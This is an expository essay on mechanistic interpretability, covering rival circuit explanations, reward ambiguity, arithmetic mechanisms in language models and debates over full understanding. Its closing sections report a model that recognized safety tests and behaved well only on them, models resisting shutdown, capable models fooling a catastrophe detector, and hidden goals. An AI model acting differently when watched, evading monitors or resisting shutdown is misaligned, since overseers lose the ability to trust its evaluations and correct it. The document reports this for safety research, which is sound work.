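| Neurons in each hidden layer | Typical number of circuit interpretations | Typical number of perfect algorithm matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

None of the trained networks had a unique circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had a unique algorithm match. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because the researchers only searched for circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a unique one, because many were equally simple. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

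These numbers overstate the problem in some respects. A network can do the same job more than once, so that several circuits are each sufficient. An accurate account would then report this instead of choosing one circuit. A circuit that works alone also may not be the one the intact network relies on.

It is also easy to find an operation that fits a neuron in an XOR network, because with four inputs, a neuron whose values are sorted into 0s and 1s can show only 2⁴ = 16 patterns. A neuron in the modular addition network takes values on 12,769 input pairs, so a wave that fits most of its variation is harder to find by luck. More complex tasks may therefore have fewer rival explanations, but nobody has counted them. The result for handwritten digits suggests that the number of circuits, at least, doesn't shrink quickly as tasks get more complex.

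Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists describe the same motions with two formulations of mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. On Woodward's view, two accounts are equally good if they give the same answer to every question about what a change would do. If their answers differ for some change, an experiment can decide between them, provided someone finds that change. But a person who wants to know what the network really computes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, needs a criterion that rejects most of the 45,543 accounts.

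### Trying to break the tie

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of online posts, studies this problem in similar toy networks, where it is sometimes possible to list every circuit. One experiment uses a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several of the network's circuits give the right answer on all four inputs.

The experiment then compares the circuits on more inputs. Neither adding small amounts of noise nor using inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), separated the best candidates. When the network was trained without noise, the circuits did differ, but one stayed closer to the network under noise and another stayed closer on distant inputs. Without noise, training constrains the network only at the four corners, so its behavior elsewhere is largely accidental, and there is little reason to expect any circuit to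 reproduce it. This is one kind of toy network, but it shows that testing on more inputs does not always identify a mechanism.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set a stricter standard. They divide the network and the proposed account into matching steps and require four things, each up to a small error rate:

1. If the account runs from the beginning, its state after every step agrees with the network's.
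2. Each step of the account also agrees when it starts from the network's actual state.
3. Replacing the network's first steps with those of the account leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

They require agreement over several steps as well as for single ones because small errors can add up, as they do in compact proofs.

Their test case is a network that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause requires at least one of two conditions to hold, such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false". There are too many formulas to run them all, so the researchers estimated error rates from a sample. The network got 99.76% of its test formulas right.

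According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first part of the network collects the two conditions of each clause. In the second part, 34 neurons test assignments of true and false to the variables. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and a neuron may respond to several of them. If any of the 34 neurons is strongly active, the network answers that the formula can be true. The researchers compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron switches on if the formula is true under at least one assignment from a list. The other uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to switch a neuron off.

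| Description of the neurons | Final answer differs from the network's | State of the 34 neurons differs |
|---|---|---|
| List of assignments | 0.3% | 31% |
| Decision trees | 1.3% | 18% |

These are upper limits with 95% confidence. The simpler description reproduces the answers better but the neurons worse, so someone who compared only the outputs would choose the description that is more often wrong about the network's internal states. Even the description that matches the neurons better gets at least one neuron's state wrong on nearly a fifth of the formulas. Requiring the steps to match therefore did not remove the need for judgment or rule out a third description that does better on both answers and neurons.

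Palumbo and colleagues also checked Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, and it passed with no mismatches on the test data. This result depends on treating two internal states as equal if the rest of the computation handles them identically. When the researchers instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the step that combines the two angles failed completely. A criterion that requires every step to match must therefore specify how closely, and a loose choice can allow several accounts to pass again. The researchers describe their requirements as necessary but don't claim that they are sufficient.

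### What a complete record of actions reveals about goals

The same problem arises with goals, where we can describe it exactly with mathematics. Suppose an agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, and we know its policy, the complete list of what it does in each state. In the standard framework, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and an agent pursues it by maximizing its total future reward. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, a number less than 1.

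Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. A reward function fits if, in every state, the agent could not expect more total future reward by taking a different action and then following the policy. Many functions fit, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy because it makes all policies equally good.

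A corridor with four cells is enough to show the difficulty. At every step, the agent can move left, move right or stay. It always moves right, and it stays once it reaches cell 4. With γ = 0.9, all of these reward functions fit:

| Reward in cells 1, 2, 3, 4 | What the agent would do if cell 4 were closed off |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | No preference |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | Go to cell 3 and stay |
| 0, 0.5, 0, 1 | Go to cell 2 and stay |
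| 0, 0, 0, 0 | No preference |

In the second row, for example, staying in cell 3 forever is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5, while moving on to cell 4 is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the agent passes through cell 3 just as it would if that cell had no value. Knowing the complete policy is therefore not enough to tell these goals apart, although they lead to different actions once the corridor changes.

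Some of the ambiguity would remain even if we watched the agent in every possible corridor. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and add this amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of moves, the added terms cancel in pairs, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same in any environment with these states.

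In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues compared how much different kinds of data reveal about an agent's reward function. A list of the best action in each state leaves the reward most ambiguous. If the agent acts somewhat randomly, and more valuable actions are more likely by a known formula, its action probabilities also reveal how much better one action is than another. The remaining ambiguity then consists of changes like the one above and changes that move reward between the possible results of a chance event without altering the average. The difference between these two kinds of data resembles the difference between a network's answers and its logits. Skalse and colleagues also point out that an ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another where the same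 action has different results.

Reading the weights of the agent's network could narrow the list further in some cases. For example, the network might contain a number for each cell and move the agent toward the highest one. If those numbers are 7.695, 8.55, 9.5 and 10, and we know that they stand for V, we can recover the reward for cell 3 as 9.5 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.5. But the agent would make the same choices with many other sets of numbers that rise toward cell 4, so training needn't produce the ones that stand for V, and the numbers alone don't establish that they represent future reward.

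The weights could also show that the network computes no reward. It might simply store the actions "right, right, right, stay", as Block's machine stores its replies. Every reward function in the table would then describe its behavior without describing anything it computes.

These cases differ in how the network would respond to a change. If it works out the value of each cell from a map of the corridor, an account of that mechanism predicts where it goes after cell 4 closes. If its four moves are fixed, it keeps pushing against the closed door. With only four cells, we could test this by closing the door, as long as the network can take the altered corridor as an input and someone thinks to try it. Reading the weights is more useful when there are too many possible changes to try. Even then, the XOR results suggest that two accounts could match the network on every corridor it has seen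 but imply different goals in the next one. The networks that Nanda, Gross, Palumbo and their colleagues studied give a single answer and stop, so those results can't show how often an account of the weights would identify a single goal.

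## What carries over to language models

Unlike the small networks in the earlier sections, language models accept too many inputs for anyone to run them all, and nobody has written down the correct output for most of those inputs. A network can have either of these properties without the other. The last two rows of the table assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Task | Possible inputs | Specification |
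|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers modulo 113 | 12,769 | Yes |
| Add two numbers of up to ten digits | 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Continue a text that consists of one token | 100,000 | No |
| Reply to a message of twenty tokens | 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ | No |

### Too many inputs, but a clear rule

Nobody can run a network on all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers, but anyone can check a single answer, and accuracy over all the sums is still exactly defined. An explanation of the weights can then support a claim about accuracy on the whole domain, as the cubic proof does for a network that finds the largest of twenty numbers.

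An account of the mechanism can also show which inputs to test. In work that began in 2023, Philip Quirke and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers with many digits. They found that the network handles each column of digits largely on its own, and that it does worst on a rare type of sum in which a carry has to pass through several columns. An extreme example is 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, where a carry from the last column travels through all the others. This happens only if the last two digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 in 100 pairs of digits, and the digits in each of the other nine columns add up to exactly 9, which is true of 10 in 100. The share of sums with such a carry is

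0.45 × 0.1⁹ ≈ 1 in 2.2 billion

A test on a million random sums would almost certainly include none with a carry long enough to make the network fail. Someone who knows how the network passes carries along can write hundreds of such sums directly. A person who only knows how to add might also suspect long carries, but the mechanism can show how long a carry has to be to cause a failure.

### No rule to check against

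A researcher could run a language model on all 100,000 one-token prompts and record which token it predicts next. The table would be complete, but it couldn't show how often the model is right, because a text that begins with "The" can continue in many ways.

For language models, the lack of a specification of correct outputs matters more than the lack of a complete table of inputs and outputs. Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates both measure an explanation by how well it accounts for a network's accuracy, which is undefined without a specification. Researchers can still run the model on a particular input and check whether their explanation predicted the output, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the output was good.

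One response is to specify only the outputs that must never occur. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a scheme that starts with a "catastrophe detector", for example a group of AI models that investigates each output for anything suspicious. Developers would search for inputs that set off the detector and train the model to set it off as rarely as possible. ARC's researchers see two main problems with this. First, rare events are hard to measure by sampling, a difficulty that their estimates from weights are meant to overcome. Second, a model more capable than the detector could produce catastrophic outputs that the detector accepts, and even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm would not count those outputs.

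### Every two-digit sum

Researchers can get back both a finite domain and a specification by giving a language model only one narrow kind of prompt. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) asked three openly available models to add two numbers from 0 to 99, a total of 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%. All three were less accurate on larger numbers.

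Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at how GPT-J represents a number. At each layer, the model's activations for a number are a list of 4,096 values. They approximated this list with nine quantities: the number itself, and a sine and cosine for each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix because it combines a line with circles.

Adding works much as it does in the modular addition network. For 36 + 59, the hand on the circle that repeats every 10 steps moves from 6 past 0 to 5, and the hand on the circle that repeats every 100 steps moves from 36 to 95. The line is needed to tell 23 from 123, because the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and all of these divide 100.

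To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran it on one sum and saved the activations for the first number. Then they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activations with the saved ones, and measured how much the logit for the first sum's answer rose. They repeated this with approximations of the saved activations.

| What they put in for the first number | Rise in the logit of the original answer |
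|---|---|
| The saved activations | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| A general statistical summary of similar size | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix preserves most of what the model needs for addition. On three of five other tasks, including division by 5 with the remainder dropped, the statistical summary did better than the helix, so the model probably stores something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

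According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of 28, move the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later neurons turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine how the neurons combine the numbers. Nanda and colleagues' account of their network's neuron layer had a similar gap.

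A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They concluded that four models, again including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each raise the scores of some plausible answers. For the prompt 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another rule might apply when the first number is even. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many rules raise its score at once.

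For each arithmetic operation, the researchers picked the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the neurons there. A program matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule from a list they had drawn up. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on prompts that didn't fit.

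The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a wave that repeats every 10 steps, so one researcher could call it a rule about last digits and another could call it part of a clock. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the clock could be one of several methods in a model, and found that the helix for the sum matters less in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models. A complete table of a model's answers to the 10,000 sums can't show which methods it uses, since both accounts try to explain the same answers.

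### What the grid leaves out

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used the same grid of 10,000 sums on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns in a model's activations that a person can interpret, and plotted how strongly each one responds to every pair of numbers. One feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table: it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

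The researchers found the same features active in ordinary prose that involves a sum but has no plus sign. For example, a person born in 1936 turns 59 in a year that ends in 5.

A plot of every two-digit sum doesn't show everything a feature does, because the model also uses the feature on other inputs. This can't happen in the modular addition network as long as the 12,769 pairs are its only inputs. Removing a feature to change a language model's arithmetic might also change how the model handles dates, and a test on all 10,000 sums wouldn't reveal that. Anthropic also says that its method shows only part of what happens inside the model.

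The tests of the helix and the heuristics covered less than the grid. The number-swapping experiment allows 100 × 99 × 100 = 990,000 combinations of two first numbers and a second number, and Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues allowed numbers and results up to 1,000 for Llama 3-8B, which gives 501,501 possible addition prompts. They used 100 prompts for each operation to locate the relevant parts of the model. Both teams ran these experiments only on sums that the model gets right. The mechanism could differ on the roughly 2,000 two-digit sums that GPT-J gets wrong.

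Even the accuracy figures depend on the wording of the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark got much worse results when they gave the models only the sum than when they added instructions, so they tried several prompts and chose one for each model. GPT-J's 80.5% is its exact accuracy on the 10,000 questions for one wording. Each other wording creates a new set of inputs, and there are too many possible wordings to test them all.

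### The dispute over full understanding

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the modular addition network, now heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In 2025 the team gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made. It also found that most existing techniques struggle with the behavior that now matters most, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use.

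Nanda and his colleagues now start from a practical problem, choose a task on which they can measure success, and try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. They want results within about ten years, and they regard full reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work. Nanda himself is more pessimistic. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

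Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He argues that understanding matters most when behavior can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to. He compares behavioral testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a debugger that shows the program's whole state. He also expects that people who know why a safety method works will better predict when it will fail. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding.

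A commenter on Gao's essay objects that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve this, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns it. The commenter thinks that is impossible, and doubts that an approach that accepts less certainty should still be called ambitious.

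Researchers at the Alignment Research Center think the ambitious side of the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding small, slightly complex ones. They call their work ambitious and mechanistic but hesitate to call it interpretability, because they don't expect people to be able to read their explanations.

Pragmatism has critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that researchers who study a model's internals do extra work and still have to beat methods that ignore the internals. It says the projects that survive are therefore those that score well, which may not be those that lead to understanding. Another critic, replying to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thinks that demanding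 such predictions discourages important science.

ARC's researchers can't yet explain a small network with 432 weights, which supports the pragmatists' view of how hard full understanding is. This doesn't show that partial understanding will be good enough, which depends on which of the three benefits of an explanation it can still provide.

### Is there still a shorter description?

The rule for modular addition, "add and take the remainder", is shorter than any explanation of the network's weights. Nobody has such a short rule for producing text, so a short explanation of a language model would be much more useful than a short explanation of a toy network.

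Attempts to break a whole language model's activations into interpretable features have gone badly. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. If the sum matched the activations exactly, researchers could replace thousands of unlabeled values with a handful of interpretable ones. In practice an error remains, and Google DeepMind says it shows no sign of going away. The team also found the size of the error hard to interpret, because nobody knows how small is small enough.

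Some narrow behaviors do have short descriptions. In GPT-J, 1% of the neurons are enough to complete 80% of the addition prompts when researchers replace the other neurons' activations with their averages. Gao reports a larger reduction in the number of parts needed to explain models that his team trained to have simple internal circuits. He compares them with a 2022 analysis of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "After Ann and Tom came in, Tom handed the keys to", which needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team explains behavior of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

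The comparison favors the newer method, because the team trained new models to be easy to explain, whereas GPT-2 is an ordinary model. Parts picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than the parts in the circuits. Gao hopes that researchers will find the same patterns in many models and won't have to start over each time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call this idea the universality hypothesis and say that, if true, it may allow researchers to apply what they learn from toy models to the largest ones. The clocks in GPT-J are some evidence for it, but the disagreement with Nikankin and colleagues makes it hard to say how strong that evidence is.

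These descriptions are short, but they cover little. A researcher can count the inputs on which a description fails if the domain is small, but with open-ended inputs the failures could be anywhere, and the description doesn't help find them.

### Is there still a reason why it works?

The proof about the clocks explains why the network gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. No such proof is possible for a chatbot as a whole, because nobody has specified the right answers. Researchers can still ask why a model behaves in a particular way, and the reason can matter even when the behavior looks perfect.

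When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behavior on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the rate of such behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts and obtained a steering vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds roughly to "this is a test". When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

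The test results alone could mean either that the model was well behaved or that it recognized the tests. Changing the model's internals gave evidence that it recognized them. But the researchers didn't need to know how it did so, and the more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed out how simple the method was. The example supports both Gao's claim that behavior can be ambiguous and the pragmatists' claim that a partial, crude look inside can help.

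The 8% figure is uncertain because subtracting a vector could also disrupt the model in other ways, which could cause some of the misbehavior. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would help. If misbehavior rose just as much, the increase would have nothing to do with recognizing tests. The researchers could compare the edited modular addition network with an exact formula, but no one knows Sonnet 4.5's true rate of misbehavior, and the vector only partly removed its awareness of being tested.

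### Can it still predict anything?

Predictions are more valuable for a language model than for a small network that can be tested on every input, because a language model can receive inputs that nobody has tried. An explanation that predicted its behavior on those inputs would provide information that no feasible amount of testing could.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Google DeepMind's team tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They expected a probe built from a few interpretable features, found by a sparse autoencoder, to work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of input. The team reports that this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders did have some success at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether the model knows facts about a person or place.

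The results of editing a model are hard to predict because later parts can compensate for a removed one, and some attention heads push against the answer that others favor. The commenter on Gao's essay says these effects are why informal arguments about a model's internals are less reliable in practice than he once hoped.

Some predictions about narrow behavior hold. Nikankin and colleagues took prompts that Llama 3-8B and the other models got right, worked out which rules should apply from the numbers in each prompt alone, and switched off the corresponding neurons. Accuracy dropped much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons for other rules, so they correctly predicted which edit would damage which input. But they tested this on a sample of arithmetic prompts, and their prediction doesn't cover what else the edit would damage.

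Researchers can also run a more direct test. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. Google DeepMind recommends this kind of prediction because it could turn out to be wrong. A successful prediction doesn't show how the model computes the direction, or whether some unusual request would lead it to refuse or comply through a different mechanism.

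### What this means for claims about goals

A complete record of an agent's actions in a small world is consistent with many goals, as in the four-cell corridor. No such record exists for a deployed language model, so any claim about its goals has to rest on samples of its behavior and a partial account of its internals.

Experiments can support a claim that a model has a certain goal. Suppose a model interferes with attempts to shut it down. It might be trying to preserve itself, or it might have taken an instruction to finish its task too literally. These explanations predict different behavior when the prompt makes clear that a shutdown takes priority, so the easiest useful experiment is to change the prompt. Google DeepMind's team has used small prompt changes to study models that resist shutdown. Evidence from a model's internals becomes more important when the model might recognize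 the experiment and adjust its behavior, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

Even then, several goals can fit the same results, and an internal pattern that correlates with a goal may do something else. The case is stronger if changing the pattern shifts the model's behavior as predicted in many different situations. For example, someone who had studied the feature for adding 6 and 9 only on sums would have been wrong about where else it matters.

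The claim that a model lacks a goal is much harder to support, because the goal might affect behavior only on rare inputs. Testing a sample of inputs can't rule that out, and neither can examining only part of the model. The demand to exclude hidden structure everywhere in the model therefore becomes a practical problem.

A failed search can still count as evidence if we know how often the search succeeds. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. Marks and colleagues knew the goal, so they had something to check an explanation against, as researchers do with modular addition.

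Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Our method finds 75% of planted goals and never reports one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls to

(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%

This assumes that goals that arise by accident in training are as easy to find as planted ones. If the method finds just 25% of the accidental ones, the chance falls only to 7.7%. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because researchers who find no accidental goal in a model can't tell whether they missed one.
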